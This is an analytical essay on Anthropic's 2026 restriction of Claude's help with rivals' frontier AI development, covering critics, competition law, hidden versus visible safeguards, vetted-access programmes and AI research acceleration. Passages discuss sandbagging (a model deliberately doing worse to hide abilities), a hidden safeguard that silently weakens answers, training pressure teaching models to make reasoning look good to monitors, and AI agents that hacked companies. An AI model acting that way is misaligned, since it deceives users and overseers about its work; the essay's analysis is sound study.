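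The leader also has to be more careful than its rivals. In the June card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models in its alignment tests. This is relevant evidence, but Anthropic chose and ran the tests. Anthropic has also made serious mistakes, several of which it disclosed in August and thezvi describes. For almost a year, a system for collecting human feedback ran without Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, across about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. In 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models' private reasoning was exposed to the process that assigns rewards. This can teach a model to make its reasoning look good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

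thezvi gives Anthropic credit for publishing these failures and considers OpenAI's recent ones worse. That makes it plausible that Anthropic is more careful than some of its rivals. It does not show that Anthropic is more careful than all of them, or careful enough to use a lead well.

A lead is also useful only while it lasts. According to thezvi, Anthropic's protections for its model weights are not meant to stop nation-states. A government that stole the weights of Model 2 could give its own developers Anthropic's strongest model, with no classifier restricting its use.

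Finally, the reply depends on rivals not working harder in response. thezvi believes that companies push forward faster when they are behind, and that Anthropic's success has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular. The restriction could add to that pressure by making it harder for rivals to use Claude to catch up. If the rival in the example worked 1.5 times as fast without the leader's model, by hiring more engineers or building better tools, it would arrive in month 20, and the leader's advantage would again be four months.

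## The case against: protecting an incumbent and closing off research

The safety case depends on the leading company using its lead well, and Anthropic's critics ask why anyone should trust it to do so. Some of the anger in June was about secrecy, which Anthropic gave up within two days. Other objections also apply to the visible restrictions. Critics argue that Anthropic profits from its own safety judgement, that it owes its success to open research, that it is concentrating power, and that customers can't rely on a tool whose rules keep changing.

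### A safety judgement that also pays

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accused Anthropic of mixing reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics". Anthropic gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not that makes anyone safer. It also decides what counts as frontier development and how many mistakes its classifier may make. A judge who owns shares in a party to a case is expected to step aside, however honest they are. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's staff could be sincere and still be the wrong people to decide whether slowing their competitors is a safety measure.

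The company had a lot of money at stake. Goldman points out that it released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. It was valued at $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Investors in such a company are paying partly for its lead over competitors.

Lambert also saw the safeguard's design as evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic openly sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model but treated AI research differently. He asked why there was no classifier for AI research if the company's leaders considered it a true safety priority. Two days later Anthropic added one, which removed the inconsistency but not the conflict of interest. Lambert gave the company credit for the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

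Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who defended Anthropic's other interventions, was more worried about the hidden safeguard's effect on other safety arguments. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that the hidden policy "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. If legislators come to see safety warnings as a sales tactic, they may also ignore warnings from people with no commercial interest.

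The usual reply, that a mixed motive doesn't make a safety argument false, is correct, but the motive does make Anthropic's word weaker evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that slowing rivals makes the world safer. A disinterested expert would recommend slowing them 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so the expert's recommendation should raise the observer's confidence to 90%. A company that profits from slowing rivals might recommend it 90% of the time if it makes the world safer and 60% of the time if it doesn't, so the company's recommendation should raise the observer's confidence only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones the company's judgement would deserve some weight, though much less than the expert's.

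Anthropic's decisions to withhold models are better evidence of its motives than its restriction on AI development. It held Mythos back from the public for about two months and has not released Model 2, and both decisions probably cost it sales. The restriction costs it very little, because few requests trigger it and customers can still pay for an answer from a weaker model, so a company that cared only about profit might well have introduced it too. An exemption for competitors with strong safeguards would reveal more about Anthropic's motives, because it would make sense for safety but not for profit.

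### What Anthropic owes to open research

Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team, objects that Anthropic is refusing others the kind of help it once received. In his letter in *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, from The Batch, he writes that the whole AI community, including Anthropic, has benefited tremendously from open research. His example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and anyone could use it to compete with Google.

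Ng asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software, or Google forbidding them to use its search engine to work on a rival one. Most people would find such rules outrageous. Yet Google and OpenAI have similar rules in their terms for AI models, and suppliers in other industries commonly refuse to supply their competitors. Anthropic's contract is therefore ordinary for its industry, but it is unusual for the product itself to enforce the rule.

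The comparison with a search engine also understates what Claude does. A search engine can find articles about how to build a search engine, but Claude can write much of the program. Anthropic could reasonably say that it is refusing to do a competitor's engineering, not just refusing to sell a general tool. Ng could answer that a general tool is now expected to write programs.

It is also hard to argue that Anthropic has a debt to repay. Google published the Transformer without asking for anything in return, and keeps the weights of its strongest models private. Anthropic publishes research too, including the design of its weapons classifier.

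The objection is more convincing as a claim about the future. Open research lasts only if people keep adding to it, and some contributors need help with the tasks Anthropic restricts. Lambert called losing access for his work "appalling" and described Anthropic as "anti-science" (quoted by Goldman).

The restriction could affect open projects even when California law would not treat their models as frontier. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which appeared shortly before Fable 5, is one such model. According to The Batch, Nvidia published its weights, training data and training recipes. The model has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, and Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. But a project of this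 size still needs distributed training infrastructure, which is on Anthropic's list.

The Next Web reports that some critics also call Anthropic hypocritical, because it trained Claude on scraped, copyrighted text before it began policing what others took from Claude. This is a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's campaign against distillation, where both sides train on someone else's text. It is less relevant to kernels, because an engineer who asks for a kernel isn't copying Claude.

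Even if these arguments about fairness are right, the restriction could still be good for safety. If helping a rival would bring a catastrophe closer, past favours would be a poor reason to help. But Anthropic has said it is uncertain how severe the risks of acceleration are, and that uncertainty is a reason to give more weight to the harm to open research.

### Who gets to build AI

Will Brown, research lead at Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training open models, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be saying "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research". Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, wrote that "concentrating these capabilities" slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall. The Next Web and Goldman quote these remarks.

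Critics worry that the advantage could compound. If the best models speed up AI research, a company that lets only its own staff use its best model for this work can build the next model sooner than its rivals, then use that one the same way and widen its lead. If AI becomes as powerful as Anthropic expects, the leading company will have enormous economic and political power. A few executives would then decide who else may build the technology.

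These critics see a longer lead as the danger, while defenders of the restriction welcome it as time for safety work. The disagreement depends largely on whether the greater risk is careless developers, which would make it safer to have fewer companies at the frontier, or a small group with power that nobody can check, which would make it safer to have more. Lambert is more worried about concentrated power. He doesn't believe that one private company will keep control of such a powerful technology, and he thinks an open ecosystem would be far safer.

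Anthropic's main reply is that most AI work is unaffected, since it expected the hidden safeguard to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is a fair answer to some of the criticism, such as Neyshabur's suggestion that Fable 5 would refuse to help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. A team that trains a model to read medical scans is doing ordinary machine learning, which Anthropic says it doesn't mean to restrict, though the team might still meet the restriction if it needed kernels for one of the unnamed chips.

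The reply is much weaker against the charge of concentrating power. Very few organisations could ever train a frontier model, and these are the ones that could challenge the leaders, so Anthropic could leave 99.9% of organisations alone and still restrict every potential challenger.

OpenAI and Google, both strong competitors to Anthropic, have their own models to help with research, so losing Claude's best help probably sets them back only slightly. Universities, start-ups and open-model groups have no equivalent, though they can still use Opus 5, open-weight models, or another company's model where its terms allow. The restriction may therefore widen the gap between the largest developers and everyone else more than it changes the balance among the largest developers. That would be an odd result for a safety measure whose stated purpose is to avoid speeding up dangerous developers, because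 the largest developers are the closest to building dangerous systems.

According to Understanding AI, critics feared that the restriction would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Outside researchers are among the few people who can check leading companies' claims about their models. Anthropic's examples of restricted work do not include benchmarking, but some safety research involves changing how a large model is trained, which can require the same infrastructure as building one.

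The way Anthropic made the decision also supports the critics. The company put AI research in the same system of safeguards as cyberattacks and biological weapons, then changed the method after an outcry, and no outside body had to approve either step. Customers and the press do have some influence, but they could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy.

Ng called the US government's June export controls on Anthropic's models an "even greater demonstration of power" than Anthropic's own restriction. He expects other countries to respond by investing in alternatives such as open-source AI, as China did with semiconductors after the United States limited its access to them.

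### Relying on a tool whose rules change

The fourth objection comes mainly from customers who have no plans to compete with Anthropic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes a small travel app whose developer trained two AI components for it. One is an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar items. The other is a reranker, which puts search results in a better order. Ready called the safeguard a "supply chain risk", partly because it was hidden.

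The visible fallback solves that problem, but Ready raised another. Techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago are now part of ordinary software. His example was CLIP, a model that connects images with text. It had been a frontier research project five years earlier, and he was now fine-tuning it for a travel start-up. Anthropic has never defined "frontier", so a company can't tell whether work that is allowed today will still be allowed when its product becomes more ambitious. The boundary could also loosen if Anthropic stops restricting techniques once they become common.

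In 2026, Anthropic's customers had to adapt as the company revised this restriction, took Fable 5 offline for a time, and began to block the cloning and reverse engineering of video games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that the video game limits also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic's new 30-day retention rule would have meant handing over its private questions, according to The Batch. Ng writes that sudden changes like these have made developers wonder whether it is safe to build on any single company's model.

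Other online services change their terms too, and Anthropic's customers have some protection. In the apps, a flagged request normally still gets an answer, and a customer who dislikes the rules can switch to another supplier. Switching is easier than with many kinds of business software because most language models accept instructions in ordinary English. But a company that has spent months testing an agent with one model will have to repeat much of that work with another, and the new supplier can change its rules too.

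Open-weight models are the best protection, since a developer can't withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded. But they were weaker in June, when the leading open-weight model on one widely used index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 53.9 and Fable 5 scored 64.9 with help from its fallback model. A company could keep an open-weight model as a backup and use the stronger model for most of its work.

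This objection is the easiest for Anthropic to address without dropping the restriction. It could define the category, name the chips, and announce changes some weeks in advance except in an emergency. More precise rules would help rivals stay just outside them, but rivals can already test the classifier by sending it requests. Honest customers who want to plan ahead have only the published description.

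### When a refusal to supply rivals is unlawful

Competition law usually lets a company choose its customers. The exceptions apply to companies with a great deal of market power, and they are narrower in the United States than in the European Union.

In the US, Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation. The leading case in which a company was held liable for refusing to deal with a rival is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company with three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner tickets to its three areas, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, which had given up profitable sales without a good business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court said that *Aspen Skiing* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

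Anthropic's restriction partly resembles that case, because the company sells Fable to the public but withholds some of the model's ability from a rival who would pay the same price. But Anthropic never willingly sold Claude for building competing models, and it can give safety as a reason for the restriction. A more recent case also favours Anthropic. Facebook once barred apps that copied its main features from using its programming interface. In 2021 a federal judge held that even a monopolist may have a general policy of refusing such access to competitors, and in 2023 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a parallel case brought by US states.

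EU law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company usually has to supply a rival only if the rival can't do without the product, a refusal would probably eliminate competition from that rival, and the company has no objective justification for refusing. The newspaper publisher that brought the case wanted to use a competitor's home-delivery network, but it lost because it had other ways to deliver its papers.

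In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it easier to challenge some platforms for refusing access. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its software for car screens, work with an app for charging electric cars. The Court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be an abuse even when the company seeking access could manage without it. Anthropic built its API for others to use, so a dominant Anthropic would face more risk under this test than under American law. But a court might not extend the rule to a rival's language model, because it doesn't run on Claude in the way the charging app was meant to run on Google's platform.

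The Court also accepted that a company may refuse access to protect the security of its platform. Anthropic gives a different reason, which is that other companies' models might be dangerous. It is unclear how a court would treat this reason, but it would probably want evidence that the restriction reduces the danger and that a milder measure would not do the same.

These rules matter only if Anthropic is dominant. US courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half its market, and EU courts generally presume dominance at 50%. In a market for general-purpose language models, Anthropic could point to close substitutes from OpenAI and Google. The Batch reported that on Agents' Last Exam, the test of long tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it answered without help from Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 23.8% of its tasks.

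A regulator could define a narrower market, such as AI help with building AI, where Anthropic's lead was sometimes larger. On KernelBench-Mega, for example, Fable 5's kernel was more than four times as fast as GPT-5.5's. But the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came much closer to Fable 5, so customers had a fairly good alternative that nobody could withdraw. A regulator would also look at revenue and the cost of switching, because test scores don't measure market share. Still, with several capable competitors, Anthropic would probably not count as dominant under either system.

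The leading companies together have more power over this kind of help than any one of them has alone. A developer that obeyed the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not use any of their models to help build a direct competitor. EU law can treat several companies as jointly dominant if they act as one in the market, but similar contracts alone would not prove that they do.

No competition authority or court in the US or the EU is known to have ruled on restrictions like Anthropic's. The nearest parallel is a reported US investigation of Arm, described in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). Arm licenses essential processor designs and now competes in data-centre chips, so, like Anthropic, it supplies companies that it competes with. US and EU authorities are also examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face EU inquiries, but over AI agents that hacked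 other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Anthropic faces an antitrust lawsuit, but over a different way of slowing AI. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The complaint consists almost entirely of public statements and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It treats an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the offer to enter the agreement. In the essay, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

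US officials have reacted to that request with much the same suspicion as Lambert. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

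Section 1 requires an agreement, so it doesn't apply to a restriction that Anthropic adopts alone. American law therefore makes it safer for a company to slow its rivals than to agree with them that everyone should slow down. If OpenAI and Google agreed with Anthropic to introduce the same classifier, rivals would find the restriction harder to avoid, but all three companies could face a Section 1 claim.

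## The case for restricting openly and giving vetted researchers access

Some people who objected to the hidden safeguard in June accept that a company may limit its own product. They want users to know when a limit applies, and some also want room for research that doesn't compete with Claude. Lambert, for example, wrote in Interconnects that the visible cybersecurity and biology filters could frustrate users, but that Anthropic was within its power to use them and "intellectually consistent" in doing so. He called the hidden limit on AI development the damaging part.

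### Whether to hide a safeguard

Anthropic hid the first version on the grounds that a safeguard people can probe has to be broader, and so catches more harmless requests. By that reasoning, it had to choose between a few mistakes that users couldn't see and a larger number that they could.

A hidden safeguard can do more harm than a visible one even if it makes fewer mistakes, because each mistake can waste far more of the user's time. Someone who gets a notice can reword the question or try another model, but someone who gets a subtly poor answer may spend a day looking for the fault in their own code. As an invented example, suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 30 answers in every million requests, and each wastes eight hours. Users lose 240 hours in all. If a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 requests per million and each wastes ten minutes, they lose only about 167 hours. A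 visible safeguard with enough false positives would still do more harm.

When a safeguard is hidden, its mistakes are also harder to correct, because users can't report them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by early August Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks, which are visible to users, by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Users' complaints gave Anthropic a reason to make the change, though they may not have caused it. If users aren't notified of blocks, a company could also widen a safeguard without anyone outside knowing.

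Because the safeguard was secret, even people whose requests it never touched couldn't be sure they were unaffected. In the original system card, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from weaker help with frontier models, and promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". Willison, commenting on Ready's post, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

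Researchers who measure models need to know which answers a safeguard has changed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, while Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a visible safeguard had switched the work to Opus 4.8, which probably explains most of the difference. A hidden safeguard leaves researchers no record of which trials it affected. For example, if the true success rates at building training software were 60% for Fable 5 and 50% for Opus 4.8, a hidden safeguard that cut Fable 5's rate to 40% on a quarter of the tasks would lower its measured rate to 55%. A researcher would then conclude that Fable 5's advantage was 5 percentage points instead of 10.

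Critics also compared the hidden safeguard to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could. Safety researchers test models for sandbagging because a model with harmful aims might use it to hide its abilities or spoil someone's work. Here, Anthropic had chosen the weaker answers and disclosed the policy in general terms, so the model had no secret aim of its own. But in both cases the user would see an assistant that appears to be trying and does badly. If companies routinely hid such safeguards, people would have good reason to distrust an assistant even when its answers weren't being weakened.

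Secrecy also may not have worked well against a determined rival. If a safeguard lowered the success rate on some kind of task from 60% to 40%, a company could usually detect the drop with about 100 attempts at that task and 100 at a comparable one. The result would be harder to interpret without an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Still, a company that can train a frontier model can afford the experiment, unlike a student with a single stalled training run.

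Anthropic made its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visible, even though a single successful attack in either area could be disastrous. If hiding a safeguard protected much better than showing it, Anthropic would have had more reason to hide those than the one for building frontier AI. Anthropic says a good visible classifier takes time to build, which may explain the difference, since it had worked on cybersecurity and biology for longer. But two days after the launch it announced a visible replacement and warned users to expect more false positives. It could therefore have launched with a visible safeguard by accepting those false positives or waiting a little.

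### The welfare of the model

Anthropic also considered whether the hidden safeguard might harm Claude itself. One concern in Section 7.6 of the June system card was the apparent distress in early prototypes. Anthropic compares it to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in Mythos Preview, in which a model repeatedly fails to give the answer it intends. Anthropic found that the released version caused no increase in distress, based on outward signs and on probes of the model's internals.

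The other concern was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised various concerns, and Anthropic writes that it had resolved the central ones by the launch, but doesn't say what they were or how. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns about it. Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve these completely, and is trying to address them to a degree that Mythos 5 finds acceptable.

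This is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether Claude has experiences that could go well or badly. Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against evidence of its internal states. Anthropic also trains its models to value honesty, so Mythos 5 would probably prefer the open version whether or not the hidden one harmed it.

The reasoning failures in the prototypes also suggest that it is difficult to weaken one ability without disturbing others. Anthropic fixed the problem it noticed before launch, but a user who ran into a similar problem afterwards could not have known its cause.

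### Effects on safety research

Much safety research uses the same tools as ordinary AI development, and nearly all safety researchers now rely on coding agents. The day after Fable 5's release, one safety researcher wrote about discussing the hidden safeguard with many friends in the field. Almost none of them could tell whether it would affect their work, and they were very hesitant to use the model. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, also said publicly that he was unsure.

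These accounts, from informal conversations within a day of the release, are good evidence that researchers were worried, but none describes an experiment that went wrong. The hidden version was in use for about three days at most before Fable 5 went offline, so it can't have spoiled much research. Since then, the closest thing to a documented case is the user whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 during work on a machine-learning preprint, and that user was happy with the answer. No safety researcher seems to have described a study that the restriction ruined.

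For most safety researchers, the secrecy probably did more harm than the restriction, because it could lead them to avoid the model altogether. Suppose Fable 5 would save a research team ten hours a week, and the safeguard would wrongly weaken 1% of the team's requests. A team that can see each fallback loses the benefit on only 1% of its work, or about six minutes a week, while a team that avoids the model out of caution loses all ten hours.

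The visible restriction could still harm safety research in future. Safety experiments that involve training a large model need distributed training infrastructure, and Anthropic's published descriptions include no exception for such experiments. Few groups outside big companies can afford them today, which may be why nobody has complained, but those few do some of the most useful independent research.

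### How Anthropic verifies users in other fields

Anthropic already makes exceptions for vetted users in cybersecurity and biology. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the same abilities can help a security team find and fix a vulnerability or help an attacker exploit it. The company's public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, but qualifying professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted. Since October 6, the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

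| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Main checks | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity, description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Also evidence of professional standing, background checks and stricter security | Two weeks, currently longer |
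| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Evidence of professional standing can include a testing accreditation, staff with recognised certificates or a redacted test report. By default, users may work only on their own organisation's systems and need separate approval to serve customers. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

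Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to check for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to Claude's most capable models for their own research and development. The company developed its life-science access with the US government and announced in August that it had enrolled its first participants. OpenAI has a similar programme for biology. It checks applicants' identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and requires a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

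Anthropic has announced no equivalent for AI development. Membership of the cybersecurity programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified security team that asks Fable 5.2 for help with a restricted kernel will presumably get the same fallback as anyone else.

Deciding who should get access would probably be much harder than building a way to grant it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes a general system in which an approved organisation receives a grant and applies it to particular groups of users. Anthropic could presumably add a grant for AI research.

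Experience strengthens an application in cybersecurity, where a firm that has spent years breaking into systems with permission is a good candidate for Red Team Access. But in AI development, the people with the most relevant experience work at frontier companies, and Anthropic wants to exclude them. Anthropic would instead have to judge what applicants intend to do with the help, which is harder to verify than a certificate.

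Applying for an exemption also raises a confidentiality problem, because a start-up would have to describe unreleased work to a company that may compete with it. If Anthropic required data retention, as it does in cybersecurity, it would also hold the start-up's code. Anthropic is preparing a service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let eligible organisations keep retained data in cloud storage they control. That would help protect the code, but Anthropic would still learn about the project from the application.

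### Exemptions for academics and safety organisations

An exemption for academics would be the easiest to start, because Anthropic already verifies many of them for a discount. Under its terms for scientists, heads of research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes can apply, and computer science is an eligible field. Once verified, they can add the other members of their groups. Anthropic could attach an exemption to the same accounts.

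Anthropic would still decide which academics to trust, and a researcher who wanted to criticise the company might worry about losing access. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a different arrangement for biology, in which research institutions vouch for scientists. The idea comes from the rules that require banks to know their customers. In AI, a university could confirm that a project was academic, and Anthropic would need to check only the university.

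A rival could get around an academic exemption by funding a university project or employing a professor part-time. Universities would also have little reason to refuse their own staff, unless Anthropic could suspend a university that vouched carelessly. Even an academic acting in good faith would probably publish a fast kernel written for a restricted chip, and any company could then use it. The exemption would therefore be safer for interpretability tools than for kernels. It would also leave out independent researchers, though Defense Access shows that Anthropic can verify individuals.

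Safety organisations are harder to define. Every large developer employs some safety researchers, so a rival's safety team could reasonably apply. Safety methods can also be commercially useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots. OpenAI's requirement that the research fit the institution's mission might separate a safety nonprofit from a company that sells models, but the company could set up a nonprofit to apply on its behalf.

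If Anthropic decided which safety groups qualified, it would be choosing who gets the best tools for checking its own claims. A panel of outside researchers would be more independent. But the field is small, so panel members would often be judging friends or competitors, and some would have worked for Anthropic or one of its rivals. Published criteria and a rule that members step aside when they have a connection would reduce the problem.

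Anthropic uses another design for some cybersecurity customers, who receive results from the model but cannot direct it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower if the user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch. In its Claude Security product, for instance, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes.

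For AI research, Anthropic could run experiments designed by outside groups and return only the measurements. This might suit some safety studies, but it can't work for kernels, because the kernel is itself the restricted output. Anthropic would also choose which experiments to run, and might be slow to run one that could embarrass it.

### Error rates, audits and appeals

An exemption doesn't help people who don't qualify, such as an engineer at a small company whose ordinary work looks like frontier development. An accurate classifier with a stable scope matters more to them. If Anthropic published its flag counts and error rates every three months, a sudden rise in flags might show that the restriction had widened, even if its published description stayed the same. However, Anthropic would be assessing its own classifier against its own definition of the category.

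An outside auditor could check the definition and the numbers, and could look for hidden safeguards, which customers can't reliably detect. Anthropic already has external evaluators test its models and uses their findings in its launch decisions. An auditor of this restriction would need to see the classifier's written rules, any changes Anthropic makes to the model for particular requests, and a sample of flagged conversations. Some of those conversations would contain customers' private code, so the auditor would have to keep them confidential and have no stake in a competing developer.

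Anthropic could weaken an audit by choosing a friendly auditor, limiting the questions or delaying the report. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, but customers might not want someone who answers to a government reading their code, and officials could use the access to press for restrictions of their own. As a compromise, Anthropic could pay for the audit while an independent body chose the auditor and published a summary.

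Appeals would help correct individual mistakes. Users who disagree with a flag can now send feedback, and Anthropic invites reports about blocks that seem unrelated to any of its categories and about legitimate security work that keeps falling back. It doesn't mention legitimate AI research that comes close to the restricted category, where an appeal would probably be most useful. In a proper appeal, someone who wasn't involved in the original decision would review it and give the user a decision, with reasons, by a stated date.

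Rivals could misuse appeals to learn exactly where the boundary is, so Anthropic might accept them only from verified accounts. Honest users would again have to show their work to a possible competitor. An outside reviewer should therefore decide any case in which the user's employer competes with Anthropic, and tell Anthropic only the result. Anthropic's own staff could handle routine cases, since users can continue with Opus 5 while they wait.

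How much of this would be worth doing depends on how much better Fable 5.2 is than Opus 5 at the restricted tasks. The larger the difference, the stronger the case for exempting researchers whom the classifier flags by mistake.

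## How much current models speed up the building of new ones

Restricting the use of the strongest models for AI development can slow a rival only if those models make the work faster. Companies have published impressive figures for the share of their code that AI writes and for how fast it completes particular tasks, but the safety argument depends on how fast a developer's models improve. That rate has risen much less, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant rise.

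### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI makes half of the work five times as fast. That half now takes one month instead of five, while the other half still takes five, so the project takes six months. The team is only 1.67 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the team would be only twice as fast.

If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the team as a whole works 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI makes the tasks it helps with five times as fast, it would have to help with 62.5% of the work to double the team's overall pace.

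Limited computing power can reduce the gain further. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes faster research labour from faster overall progress, partly because research also needs chips. A team that designs experiments 1.67 times as fast may spend longer waiting to run them. In a rough model where progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, 1.67 times as much labour with the same chips gives only 1.29 times as much progress. But AI can also get more work out of the same chips by writing faster kernels, so help with kernels may speed up progress more than the hours it saves would on their own.

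### Code and individual tasks

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code. That figure alone doesn't measure how much time the company saved, because an engineer may spend a long time explaining a task to the model and checking the result, and much of research isn't coding.

Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in code output, but called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, also argues that the gain to researchers is much smaller, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions behind this argument. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of the time, then staff could do at most twice as much of both even if code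 took no time to write. If they write eight times as much code, much of it must be code they would once have thought not worth writing, such as quick tests of unlikely ideas.

Staff are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate the benefit. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

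The tools in that trial are now very old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports newer results in which AI seemed to speed developers up, but METR no longer trusted the study's design because developers were opting out. The tasks they least want to do by hand are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the newer results may understate the benefit. No controlled trial of researchers at a frontier developer seems to have been published in 2026.

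Tests of the models themselves have become less useful as the models improve. Anthropic used to give each model a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. By June, Mythos 5 had passed the top human threshold on all but one task, so Anthropic stopped relying on the tasks to rule out dangerous acceleration. On the hardest kernel task, the model achieved a 431-fold speed-up, and Anthropic considers a 300-fold speed-up equal to 40 hours of human work. The task it didn't pass was writing a compiler, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold.

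One of these tests, which measured how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model, also gave results that depended on which processor it ran on. After Anthropic standardized the processor, Opus 4.7's average speed-up rose from 35-fold to 51-fold.

Harder tests are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

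METR has added longer tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

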